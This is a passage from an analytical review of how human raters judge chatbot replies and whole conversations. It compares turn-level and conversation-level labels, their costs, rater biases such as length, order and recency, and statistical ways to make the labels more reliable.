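Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, had the same conversations judged in different ways. Forty-six students held 400 text conversations with four chatbots, including BlenderBot 2, a successor to the main model in the Facebook study. The conversations averaged 30 turns, about fifteen of them the chatbot's. Afterwards the students scored their conversations from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as relevance, consistency and overall quality, and chose the better conversation in each pair.

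Paid annotators who had not taken part in the conversations then judged them on the eight qualities. They scored every reply, scored whole conversations, and chose between pairs of whole conversations. The researchers didn't ask them to choose between individual replies, because the replies in each pair would have followed different conversation histories.

The fourth method, ABC-Eval (Annotation of Behaviors in Chat Evaluation), was new. Annotators mark whether each reply shows particular behaviours. There were sixteen at first, including contradicting itself, ignoring what the user just said, getting a fact wrong and showing empathy. A conversation's score for each behaviour is the share of its replies that show it.

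Annotators did not reach usable agreement on these labels at first. In the first pilot, they had to keep track of four to nine labels at once, and alpha was only 0.18. Finch and colleagues then split the labels into smaller tasks of one to four each. Among annotators with graduate training, who took part in both rounds, alpha rose from 0.39 to 0.50. For the main study, each annotator first had to label three practice conversations and pass a test on the last one.

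To measure agreement, a second annotator judged 100 of the conversations and 50 of the pairs. Most behaviour labels had a higher alpha than most of the scores and comparisons. Scores for single replies, scores for whole conversations and comparisons were about equally reliable, so it made little difference whether annotators judged one reply or a whole conversation. Asking a specific yes/no question raised agreement, as it did in the studies of single turns, though some of the gain may have come from the practice and screening included in the behaviour-label method.

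Finch and colleagues next tested how well each label predicted the students' own ratings. Behaviour labels generally did better than the corresponding scores, and comparisons did worst. The best predictors concerned emotional understanding, relevance, consistency and common-sense errors. Whether the chatbot got encyclopedic facts right hardly mattered. One might expect this, since the students were chatting for a gift card and had less reason to care about facts than the woman with the ferry to catch.

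Together, the behaviour labels also explained more of the differences in quality than any other method's labels did. Having more labels made this easier, as there were sixteen behaviour labels and only seven qualities in each of the other methods (excluding overall quality), but the researchers used a measure of fit that penalises extra predictors.

When annotators rated whole conversations, their scores for different qualities largely predicted one another. Scores for single replies were more distinct. This could mean that people judge particular qualities better one turn at a time. But one annotator gave a conversation all eight of its scores in a single sitting, while the eight turn scores were separate tasks. Someone who enjoys a conversation may well score it higher on everything, so the difference could come from how the researchers divided the work.

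### Sensitivity and cost

Finch and colleagues compared four chatbots, which make six pairs. Sensitivity here means the number of those pairs that showed a statistically significant difference on a label, at the 5% threshold. The counts are based on 32 conversations per chatbot or 32 comparisons per pair, and the table averages them over each method's labels. The prices assume the study's rate of 20 dollars an hour.

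| Method | What the time covers | Median minutes | Price | Pairs told apart, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for every reply | 1 conversation, 8 qualities | 19.9 | $6.65 | 3.3 |
| All behaviour labels | 1 conversation, 16 behaviours | 25.6 | $8.53 | 3.3 |
| Selected behaviour labels | 1 conversation, the final set | 15.2 | $5.06 | – |
| Scores for whole conversations | 1 conversation, 8 qualities | 2.8 | $0.94 | 2.3 |
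| Choice between conversations | 2 conversations, 8 qualities | 4.4 | $1.45 | 0.8 |

On these figures, turn scores cost about seven times as much as conversation scores. However, the 19.9 minutes cover eight passes through the conversation, one for each quality, so a single quality takes about 2.5 minutes, or 83 cents. Scoring a whole conversation on one quality can't be much cheaper, since most of the 2.8 minutes presumably goes on reading. The extra cost of turn scores is therefore large only when a developer wants scores on many qualities.

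For overall quality, the quality most developers care about, turn scores distinguished four of the six pairs and conversation scores distinguished one. Finch and colleagues still suggest that conversation scores may be the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality, but their figures don't clearly support this.

The advantage of turn scores may be smaller than it looks. Thirty-two conversations produce 32 conversation scores but nearly 500 turn scores. These turn scores are not all independent, because replies in the same conversation share a user, a topic and usually an annotator. An irritable annotator, for example, could lower fifteen scores at once. A statistical test that treats the scores as independent will therefore produce too many false positives.

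The poor result for comparisons has a simple explanation too, which is that there were few of them. With 32 comparisons and no ties, a chatbot must win at least 23, or 72%, to pass the threshold. The 70% win rate from whole-conversation comparisons in the Facebook study would have fallen short. That study collected 324 choices for a typical result, enough to establish a much smaller difference. Annotators in Finch's study also had to read two conversations for each comparison, so a fixed number of conversations yields half as many results.

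Holding each conversation also took a student about eight minutes. Including that time, a conversation with all eight turn scores takes 28 minutes of work, and one with all eight conversation scores takes 11. For the same money, a developer who scored whole conversations instead of turns could collect and score about two and a half times as many. That would shrink the random error in the average score by more than a third, and the annotators would see a wider range of users and subjects.

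The times are out of date. Annotators spent 2.5 minutes on about fifteen replies, or about ten seconds on each reply and the user's message before it. That is feasible when a chatbot answers in a sentence or two. Many replies from current assistants run to several hundred words, and some need checking, so judging either turns or whole conversations must now take far longer.

### Do turn scores add up?

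Turn scores alone may not be enough to judge a conversation, because one bad turn can ruin the result while the average stays high. Suppose a man asks an assistant to scale up a cake recipe for a wedding with eighty guests. Nine of its ten replies are good, with the right amount of flour, the right tins and a suitable filling, but the seventh turns eight teaspoons of salt into eight cups. If good replies score 1 and bad ones 0, the conversation averages 0.9, even though the cake would be inedible.

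A conversation with nine good replies and one that repeats a tip about baking paper also averages 90%. A finer scale helps only a little, since nine 5s and a 1 still average 4.6 out of 5. Averages can also hide a fault spread over several replies, such as the slow planning in the island conversation. The annotator gave that conversation a 3 as a whole, although its turn scores averaged 4.

Smith and colleagues examined how people actually combine turns. Their single-model workers had marked each of six replies and then scored the whole conversation, so the researchers could fit a regression that predicts the final score $Y$ from the six marks:

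$$Y = b_0 + b_1 s_1 + b_2 s_2 + \dots + b_6 s_6$$

Here $s_1$ is the mark for the first reply, and $b_1$ is its weight. Later replies generally had larger weights, whereas the six weights would be equal if people simply averaged the turns. The researchers suspect a recency bias, meaning that workers remembered the latest replies best when they gave the final score. That is plausible for small talk, where the sixth reply matters no more than the second.

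When the user has a task, the last turn may deserve its extra weight, because a user who finally gets what they came for has good reason to be pleased. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) reports that a successful suggestion in the final turn influenced the overall impression more than the preceding turns did. It also shows that people forgive some bad turns. Of the turns that annotators judged relevant, 96% belonged to a satisfactory conversation, but so did 43% of the irrelevant ones.

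Research on voice assistants suggests the same. In *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations*, Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues (2020) studied 3,129 Alexa conversations in which experts had scored the turns and users had rated the conversations. The researchers note that a user may be dissatisfied even when most turns succeeded, so they built a model that learns how much weight to give each turn. Its predictions correlated at 0.70 with the users' ratings, compared with 0.63 for an earlier kind of model that relied on the average turn score. The two models also differed in other ways, so the weights may not explain all of the improvement.

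*Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2023) describes a more direct test, in which a model predicted whether a conversation had a good or bad overall rating. Using only combined information about the turns, the model reached an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect. Adding information about the conversation as a whole raised the score to 0.81. Turn-level information therefore predicts overall ratings fairly well, but it doesn't capture everything people respond to.

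How well turn labels match a rating of the whole conversation depends partly on who gives that rating. Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021) analysed spoken conversations in *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* and found that the average turn label tracked outside readers' overall ratings reasonably well, but not the users' own.

A conversation score can reflect the ruined cake, but it doesn't show which turn was responsible. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) argues that overall results dilute the few turns that decide whether a user is satisfied. Turn labels are useful for finding out what to fix, even when their average is misleading.

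Smith and colleagues tried two ways of combining judgments of turns with judgments of whole conversations. When they averaged each worker's marks on the replies with the worker's final score, they could tell models apart slightly sooner than with the final score alone. The best average gave the final score five to ten times the weight of the marks. Mixing turn-by-turn choices with choices between whole conversations worked less well. Against the Reddit model, the mixture gave a preference win rate of 69%, compared with 93% for turn-by-turn choices alone, though the mixture contained five whole-conversation choices for every turn-by-turn choice.

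### Newer datasets

Nobody appears to have repeated either of the 2022 comparisons with assistants from 2025 or 2026. The closest work is *INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which presents a dataset built from conversations that mix text and images. Thirty full-time annotators rated individual turns first and then the whole conversation. They rated turns on four qualities, such as whether the picture matched the text, and conversations on five, such as whether the assistant kept track of what came earlier.

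Annotators agreed on an average of 84.8% of the turn ratings (83% to 86%, depending on the quality being rated) and 82.2% of the conversation ratings (81% to 84%). This small gap fits common sense, since a conversation gives people more to weigh. But the margins of error are two to three and a half points, and annotators answered different questions at the two levels. The percentages are also not corrected for chance, and a quality-control team reviewed the annotations, which may have increased agreement.

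Chen and colleagues found conversations in which the replies scored well individually, but the conversation drifted away from what the user wanted or left out a crucial step. They also trained models to predict the human labels. Training on turn labels helped to predict conversation labels, and training on conversation labels helped even more to predict turn labels. The researchers attribute this to overall preferences being more stable than preferences about a single turn, which depend on the moment. The way they collected the labels could also explain it, because annotators who have just rated every turn will probably have those ratings in mind when they judge the whole conversation.

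Language models had trouble judging both turns and whole conversations. Chen and colleagues report that models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and o4-mini, agreed with people on about 60% of turn ratings and a markedly smaller share of conversation ratings. When choosing the better of two candidates, the models matched the human choice only 50% to 55% of the time for both turns and conversations. Newer models may do better.

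InterMT doesn't show whether judging turns or judging whole conversations works better for current assistants. AI systems wrote both sides of its conversations, so there was no user whose satisfaction the ratings could predict. The study also didn't test which kind of label takes less work to tell two assistants apart.

Some of the 2022 results probably apply to current assistants better than others. Turn-by-turn choice worked best when one of the models being compared often failed to make sense, which leading assistants now seldom do. Two of them are more likely to differ in whether they follow a constraint from ten turns earlier, or stick to a plan that no longer suits the user. An annotator who has read the whole history carefully can spot the missed constraint in a single reply, but she may have to look at the conversation as a whole to see that the plan is unsuitable.

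## Which biases affect the judgment, and does it matter who judges?

Even careful annotators have habits that affect their judgments. How much harm a habit does depends largely on whether other annotators share it. Write $y_{ij}$ for the score that judge $j$ gives to reply $i$:

$$y_{ij} = q_i + b_i + s_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $q_i$ is how good the reply is for the user, $b_i$ is a bias that all judges have for or against that reply, $s_j$ is how lenient the judge is, and $e_{ij}$ covers everything else, including mistakes and personal taste. Averaging several judges' scores for the same reply shrinks $s$ and $e$. With nine judges, their typical size falls to a third. But neither averaging nor training a reward model on thousands of labels reduces $b$.

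| Bias | How it works | Effect of averaging over more judges |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Judges treat length as a sign of quality | Remains |
| Order | The reply seen last is fresher in the mind | Remains, unless judges see the replies in different orders |
| Strictness | Judges use the same scale differently | Shrinks |
| Halo effect | One overall impression colours every score | Shrinks only where judges' impressions differ |
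| Fatigue | Tired judges slip or take shortcuts | Slips shrink, but common shortcuts remain |
| Recency and the peak–end rule | The last and most intense moments dominate memory | Remains |

### Length

A long reply looks thorough, and noticing the extra paragraphs is much easier than checking whether they add anything. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much length affected lawyers' comparisons of legal documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers had asked the model for excellent, good or intermediate work, and the better document in a pair was nearly always the longer one. Twelve of the lawyers later judged 300 of their pairs again, with the weaker document replaced by a new version longer than the excellent one. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

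To separate length from quality, Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helps the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If $Q$ is the advantage from quality and $L$ the advantage from length, in percentage points, then

$$50 + Q + L = 70.3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 50 + Q - L = 43.7$$

This gives 13.3 points for length and 7.0 for quality, so about two thirds of the original advantage was associated with length. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of 6% to 57% for quality's share.

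Some of the length advantage may be deserved, since a longer legal analysis can cover more, and the weaker documents may have improved when the model could write more. But in the original comparisons, the excellent or good document won about as often when it was slightly longer as when it was far longer, which would be surprising if the lawyers were rewarding the extra content. The median comparison also took only 1.9 minutes, and half the pairs differed in length by about 600 words or more, so many lawyers must have skimmed.

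Medical training doesn't seem to remove the preference for length either. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) had more than 700 clinicians make 26,804 choices between replies from 13 models, including GPT-5. The replies they chose tended to be longer. In the 5,168 comparisons where the researchers could test what predicted the choice, length, clarity and completeness together predicted it slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (pseudo-R² of 0.588 against 0.551, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

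Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. This seems too strong, because clarity and completeness are real merits in a medical answer. The clinicians also rarely chose a reply they themselves had rated as less accurate (2.1% of choices) or more harmful (4.0%). But the researchers are right that more votes can increase confidence in a ranking without making it a measure of safety.

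Length differences can also be tiny. In the data analysed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen replies averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. But even a slight skew towards length can matter in training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites 2024 research showing that RLHF greatly amplifies it. This makes sense because, on almost any prompt, a model can raise its score more easily by adding a paragraph than by being right more often.

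Reward models don't all favour length, however. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics. The oldest picked the correct solution 84% of the time when it was longer than the incorrect one, but 50% when it was shorter. The four newer models all did better when the correct solution was shorter. One of them picked it 81% of the time when it was shorter and 56% when it was longer.

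### Order of presentation

People who read or hear two replies in sequence remember the second more clearly when they decide. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), 94 people rated pairs of replies from 1 to 100, with one group reading text and the other hearing synthetic speech. Both groups received the replies one at a time and favoured the second by an estimated 2.6 points. Showing two texts side by side probably weakens this effect, but most people will still read one of them first.

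Judges share this order bias, but if half of them see each reply first, it cancels out of the average and only adds noise. If a developer always shows the newest model's reply second, adding judges won't remove the bias, and the reward model will learn to give higher scores to whatever is distinctive about the newest model.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reports that labels in the MultiPref dataset favour reply B over reply A by 1.78 to 1. An order effect could cause this skew, but so could better models supplying reply B more often.

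### Strictness and the halo effect

Two judges can rank every reply in the same order and never give the same reply the same score. The annotator in the island example scored the four replies 4, 4, 5 and 3, and a stricter one might have given 3, 3, 4 and 2. This does little harm if both judges score every model equally often. But if the stricter judge scores most of one model's conversations, that model will look worse than it is. Asking judges to choose between two replies largely avoids the problem, because each judge applies the same standard to both.

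In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) recruited 124 crowd workers to rate conversations in which one person recommended films to another. After excluding seven workers, they had 1,053 ratings of 200 conversations, and each rating covered 18 qualities. Both speakers were human and the workers rated whole conversations, so the results apply only indirectly to single AI replies.

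The researchers measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between conversations:

$$R = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{conversation}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{conversation}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judge}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

The reliability of a single judge's ratings ranged from 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed to 0.30 for satisfaction and accuracy. Averaging the ratings of about five judges raised it to between 0.41 and 0.69. By the same formula relating reliability to the number of judges, reaching 0.8 would take about ten judges for satisfaction and about thirty for humanness.

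Müller and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to some judges being stricter than others. Their main evidence is that a simpler reliability measure, with no separate term for the judge, was zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. But the formula above also counts differences in strictness as disagreement, because its denominator includes the variation between judges, so the two measures should give similar values. Krippendorff's alpha, which also doesn't adjust for strictness, was 0.28 for satisfaction. The zeros may therefore come from a problem in fitting the simpler model.

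Judges vary in strictness, as did the crowdworkers who judged natural-sounding turns for Zheng and colleagues. But Müller's published figures don't show how much of the disagreement this caused.

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920. He noticed that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were more closely correlated than those traits plausibly are. The officers seemed to form a general opinion of each man and let it influence every score.

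Müller and colleagues found a similar pattern. Ratings of satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the system were correlated, as were ratings of accuracy, usefulness and ease of use, and the two groups were also closely correlated with each other. They conclude that many of these qualities reflect one overall impression. This is probably part of the explanation, but an accurate recommendation is also more likely to be useful and satisfying, and correlations alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Five qualities, including humanness and rapport, were less correlated with the others. However, their ratings were among the least reliable, and noisy ratings correlate weakly with everything, so judges may not have distinguished these qualities as well as it appears.

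The halo effect matters most in training when developers want separate rewards for separate qualities. If annotators like a friendly tone and rate friendly replies higher for accuracy, the accuracy reward will encourage friendliness. Averaging ratings across annotators helps if only one of them likes the tone, but not if nearly all of them do.

### Fatigue

In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported that people who watched a pointer for rare double jumps missed more of them after the first half hour. Annotation is more varied, but it is also long and repetitive.

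*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports on three students who labelled about 3,500 Setswana tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which suggests they were paying less attention.

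The best predictor of agreement was the time between the students' labels. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute, and 0.65 when the labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that exams and deadlines led the students to spread out their work. Students who reached the same tweet in the same minute may also have been sitting together and talking. That would inflate the early agreement and make the later fall weaker evidence of fatigue.

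Broukhim and colleagues found no drift in average ratings over 20 pairs of replies, although people worked faster over time. They take this as a sign that people became more efficient. But tired judges may become less consistent without becoming more or less generous, and average ratings wouldn't show that.

Fatigue probably adds mostly random errors to training data, which can average out in a large dataset. The greater danger is that tired annotators rely more on shortcuts such as length, because these errors consistently favor the same kind of response.

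### Memory

People recall the last words of a list especially well. In 1966, Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz showed that this recency effect disappears if people count for 30 seconds before recalling the list. The effect therefore seems to depend on the last words still being in mind, as the last turns of a conversation are when someone rates it as soon as it ends. Later turns carried more weight in the regression by Smith and colleagues and in a 2021 analysis by Ghazarian and colleagues.

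The peak–end rule concerns how people judge an experience afterwards. Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues tested it in 1993 by asking people to hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. Another trial added 30 seconds in which the water became slightly warmer but stayed unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, most people chose the longer one, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. They seemed to judge each trial by its worst moment and its end, and to give little weight to its length.

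If people judge conversations in the same way, their ratings will depend mainly on the best or worst reply and the last one, and wasted time will count for too little. In the island conversation, the last reply was also the worst, scoring 3, and the annotator gave the whole conversation a 3. She said the planning had been slow, but the peak–end rule would have predicted the same rating.

An assistant trained on such ratings could learn to finish well instead of helping throughout. Judging each reply as it arrives should reduce the problem, because the judge doesn't have to remember how good the earlier replies were. But the findings about cold water may not apply to a conversation about ferries, especially since someone reading a transcript can scroll back.

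### Participants and outside readers

Third-party annotators have to work out what the user wanted, which the user already knows. In *What is wrong with you?*, Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters in 687 spoken conversations between Alexa users and a chatbot. The users rated their own conversations from 1 to 5. An annotator later read each transcript, marked every reply as appropriate or not, and also rated the conversation.

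The average turn label correlated at 0.50 with the annotator's conversation rating, but at only 0.16 with the user's. The turn labels therefore accounted for about a quarter of the variation in annotators' ratings and less than 3% in users' ratings. The correlation with annotators' ratings is probably somewhat inflated, because the same annotator labeled the turns and rated the conversation, and one impression could have influenced both.

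Ghazarian and colleagues suggest several reasons why annotators' ratings differ from users' ratings. Annotators could reread the conversation, while users of a spoken system may have forgotten the earlier turns. Annotators also saw only a transcript, so they couldn't hear the user's tone of voice. And ratings on a five-point scale tend to be inconsistent. An automatic measure of sentiment, based on the user's words and voice, correlated at 0.38 with the user's rating, which fits the explanation about tone.

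The researchers also published ConTurE, a separate set of 119 written conversations in which three crowd workers rated each reply from 0 to 2. Alpha for these ratings was 0.31. This shows how noisy labels for single replies can be, though it doesn't measure the reliability of the labels in the Alexa data.

A similar gap appears in written conversations with newer models, where tone and forgotten turns can't easily explain it. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025), people chatted with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 and rated how much they liked the conversation. Three outsiders then rated some of the conversations as if they had been the user. The correlation between the users' and outsiders' ratings was 0.14 for 50 conversations about personal experiences, which is not statistically significant, and 0.35 for 46 conversations about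 factual topics.

Some of this gap is probably noise, since the outsiders didn't agree well with each other either (alpha was below 0.25). Even with an alpha of 0.25, the average of three outsiders' ratings would have a reliability of 0.5 and couldn't be expected to correlate above about 0.7 with even a perfectly consistent user's ratings.

Older data suggest that the usual disagreement between judges can explain most of the difference between participants' and outsiders' ratings. In *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2023) returned to the 400 student conversations from their earlier study. On overall quality, the students who had chatted agreed with outside crowd workers at an alpha of 0.23, while crowd workers agreed with each other at only 0.29. These were low-stakes chats with chatbots of the time, and outsiders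 may do worse when the user has a private goal.

Outsiders also struggle when researchers explicitly ask them to judge from the user's point of view. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people guessed which of two systems a user would find more satisfying, and two people gave the same answer only 47.4% of the time (kappa 0.189). *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared readers' labels of the emotions in written posts with the writers' own labels. Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion.

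### Reading and listening

Broukhim and colleagues also show that which of two replies people prefer can depend on whether they read or hear them, even when the words are the same. About nine people rated each reply in each medium, and the same reply had the higher average in both for only 53 of 100 prompts. If the medium made no difference, and the gap between two replies were as reliable as the average ratings (0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio), about 78 would have matched. The gaps are probably less reliable than that, so noise accounts for part of the mismatch. But in a separate test, the effect of the medium varied between prompts by more than chance would explain.

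The winner changed for 68% of prompts that made sense only in light of the previous turn, compared with 35% of prompts that could stand alone. Everyone in the main experiment read the earlier conversation as text, so listeners had to switch from reading to listening, which may have made the connection between turns harder to follow.

People rated longer replies higher in both text and audio, and the effect was about 40% stronger in text. That difference only just reached statistical significance, but it is plausible because listeners can't see how long a reply is or skim it. In a smaller follow-up where people also heard the earlier conversation, the length effect was close to zero.

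Developers of voice assistants often convert existing text data into speech, and these results suggest that preference labels collected on the text may not apply to the spoken versions. The study used synthetic voices to read replies written for the screen, so replies written for speech might give different results.

### Students, crowd workers and experts

Finch and colleagues also compared crowd workers with eight outside students and three chatbot developers. Agreement between groups was low, with alpha rarely above 0.5. The developers agreed with the other groups about individual conversations at least as well as those groups agreed among themselves, but they saw larger differences between the chatbots. Finch and colleagues sensibly advise against using developers to predict what ordinary users will think, although three developers are too few to show whether their judgments reflect expertise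 or personal habit.

Jha compared crowd workers with screened experts in MultiPref, where two people from each group judged every pair of replies. On the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha takes this as evidence that the choice of annotators matters for individual labels.

But inconsistency could produce the same result even if experts and crowd workers had the same preferences. Suppose everyone picks the better reply 80% of the time, which is roughly what the repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* imply. Two people from one group will then both be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. Among the pairs of replies on which each group is unanimous, the two groups will choose opposite winners 11% of the time (2 × 0.64 × 0.04 / 0.68²).

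Switching from experts to crowd workers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, which is more convincing evidence of a difference between the two groups. The ranking of the six models stayed the same, but Jha calculates that if twenty models were spread over the same range, at least two would almost certainly swap places. Jha's three language-model judges also agreed with the crowd majority more often than with the expert majority, by 4 to 7 points, so how well an automatic judge agrees with humans depends partly on which humans it is compared with.

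Differences between groups are easier to interpret when a question has a right answer. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Students were right 80.8% of the time and crowd workers about 69%. Crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English scored about the same as those who didn't, so asking people whether they are experts is evidently a poor way to find good judges.

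Expertise may also help with some questions about tone. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) examined replies to people who were describing their troubles. In 48% of the conversations where experts found the reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought it validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. A larger group is more likely to contain a dissenter, so the 48% may exaggerate the gap, but the experts' consistency suggests they had learned to notice something many crowd workers missed. The comparison doesn't show whether the people describing their troubles would have agreed with the experts.

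## How can turn-level labels be made more dependable?

Developers can make turn-level labels more dependable by narrowing the question, choosing and training raters more carefully, collecting more ratings, dropping weak labels, or using AI judges. Most of these methods reduce random error but do little to correct a bias that all raters share.

The best-supported way to make turn-level labels more dependable is to ask a narrower question. Finch and colleagues, for example, found that agreement rose with yes/no behaviour labels. But a narrow question can be too easy to pass. When Subasic and colleagues asked whether each reply was a reasonable way to continue the conversation, every model scored well above 80% of the maximum, so the scores barely distinguished GPT-3.5 from GPT-5.

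### Rating or choosing

Developers usually ask people to choose between two replies because they assume comparing is easier than scoring. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this assumption in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), a CoMeDi workshop paper, with 33 graduate students and 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic's dataset. Each student scored 80 replies one at a time from 1 to 5. In a separate session, the student compared the same replies in 40 pairs, saying which was better and whether it was a little or much better. Two students judged each item.

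Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for choices. These figures aren't quite comparable, because scores rate a single reply and choices rate the gap between two. When the researchers converted the scores into choices by treating the higher-scored reply as preferred, kappa was 0.38, compared with 0.40 for direct choices. They found no evidence that choices gave better data.

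A student's scores and choices led to the same verdict only 60% of the time, counting ties. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that scoring and choosing measure somewhat different things. They may be right, but nobody answered the same question twice in the same format, so the mismatch could also come from students being inconsistent.

Pooling the two formats, which gave four labels per pair, barely changed alpha (0.45 against 0.44). But alpha measures how well individual labels agree, so the average of four labels can be more reliable than the average of two even if alpha stays the same.

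Neither pairwise choices nor scores are clearly more reliable, so developers can choose between them on other grounds. Pairwise choices cancel out differences in strictness between raters. Scores work for logged replies that have no alternative to compare against, and they can show that both replies in a pair are bad.

### Training and screening

Training gives raters a common standard, and screening removes people who are careless or lack the necessary knowledge. There is little direct evidence that either makes labels more dependable. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students had an hour of training. The annotators hired by Subasic and colleagues completed a paid pilot, but their kappa still averaged only 0.33. Neither study had an untrained group for comparison. OpenAI compared screened and unscreened labellers for InstructGPT, and the unscreened ones agreed with each other slightly more.

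Screening raters by how often they agree with others is risky because it removes those with unusual tastes along with the careless. It's safer to include some questions with a right answer, such as whether a timetable lists a Sunday boat, or to repeat a few items and look for raters who contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters can still shift the average verdict, so developers should compare the results with and without them.

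### Averaging and voting

If raters make independent errors, averaging their scores cancels some of the error and leaves the real differences between replies. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability $R_k$ of an average over $k$ raters from the reliability $R_1$ of a single rater:

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

The best single-rater reliability in the study by Müller and colleagues was 0.30. Averaging the ratings of five people would raise it to (5 × 0.30) / (1 + 4 × 0.30), or 0.68. Their conversations had 5.3 ratings each on average, which gives the 0.69 they reported. Reliability would be 0.46 with two raters and 0.81 with ten, so adding a second rater improves it more than going from five to ten.

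Averaging doesn't remove a shared bias, though. Suppose half of the variation that raters agree on reflects real quality, and the other half reflects a liking for long replies that is unrelated to quality. The correlation between the average score and quality is then $\sqrt{0.5 \times R_k}$, which is 0.58 with five raters and can't exceed 0.71 however many raters there are.

Majority voting works in a similar way when raters choose between two replies and one is better. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time. With three raters, the majority is right if all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), which adds up to 78%. With five raters, the majority is right 84% of the time, and with nine, 90%.

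These figures assume that raters make errors independently. Suppose that in four fifths of the pairs the better reply also looks better, and each rater picks it 80% of the time. In the remaining fifth it looks worse, like the reply that hedged about winter sailings, and each rater picks it only 30% of the time. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five is right on 94% of the ordinary pairs and 16% of the misleading ones, or 79% overall.

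Adding more raters hardly helps. Accuracy peaks at just under 81% with 13 raters, then falls towards 80% because a larger group is even more likely to get the misleading pairs wrong. To judge those pairs correctly, raters need better information, such as the ferry timetable or perhaps the later turns.

### Keeping only strong preferences

Developers can also keep only the pairs in which a rater called one reply much better, since people seem to repeat strong preferences more often than slight ones.

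Keeping only the strong preferences is expensive. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, raters called one reply much better in 36% of their judgments and a little better in 44%, and saw no difference in the other 20%. A developer would therefore pay for nearly three labels for each one used.

Another approach is to drop the pairs on which raters disagree most. Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the 13% of pairs on which two students were at least three steps apart on a five-step scale, and kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.72. As with Nvidia's filtering, much of this rise is circular, because removing the largest disagreements raises measured agreement.

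Both filters leave mostly pairs with an obvious winner. A reward model trained on them therefore has few examples to learn from of close calls between good replies, which are common once an assistant is good. A rater may also strongly prefer a reply for the wrong reason, such as its length. Giving slight preferences less weight in training, instead of discarding them, would keep some of their information.

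### Spending a fixed budget

Paying a fifth person to rate the same reply leaves less money for rating new conversations. The best way to split the budget between more raters per reply and more conversations depends on what the developer wants to know.

Suppose a developer has 40 hours of paid time to estimate the average quality of an assistant's replies. Holding a conversation takes eight minutes, as it did for the students in Finch's study, and produces six replies. A rater needs one minute for each reply. Scores are scaled so that single ratings have a variance of 1, of which 0.1 comes from differences between conversations, 0.2 from differences between replies in the same conversation, and 0.7 from the raters. A single rater's reliability is then 0.30 again. With $C$ conversations, $T$ judged replies in each and $m$ raters per reply, the standard error of the average is

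$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{C} + \frac{0.2}{CT} + \frac{0.7}{CTm}}$$

| Plan | Conversations | Standard error, independent rater errors | Standard error, with strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 raters on all six replies | 63 | 0.050 | 0.055 |
| 2 raters on all six replies | 120 | 0.040 | 0.048 |
| 1 rater on all six replies | 171 | 0.038 | 0.049 |
| 1 rater on one reply | 266 | 0.061 | 0.061 |

Using five raters per reply is a poor choice here because it leaves money for only 63 conversations. Judging one reply per conversation is worse, because the developer pays for eight minutes of talk and uses only a fraction of it.

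The last column assumes that 0.2 of the raters' 0.7 is strictness, which a rater applies to every reply in a conversation, and that each conversation has its own raters. Adding a second rater then becomes slightly better than adding conversations. But if the conversations are already available in a log, it is better to spread the judgments over more of them, at least until raters spend most of their time reading conversation histories.

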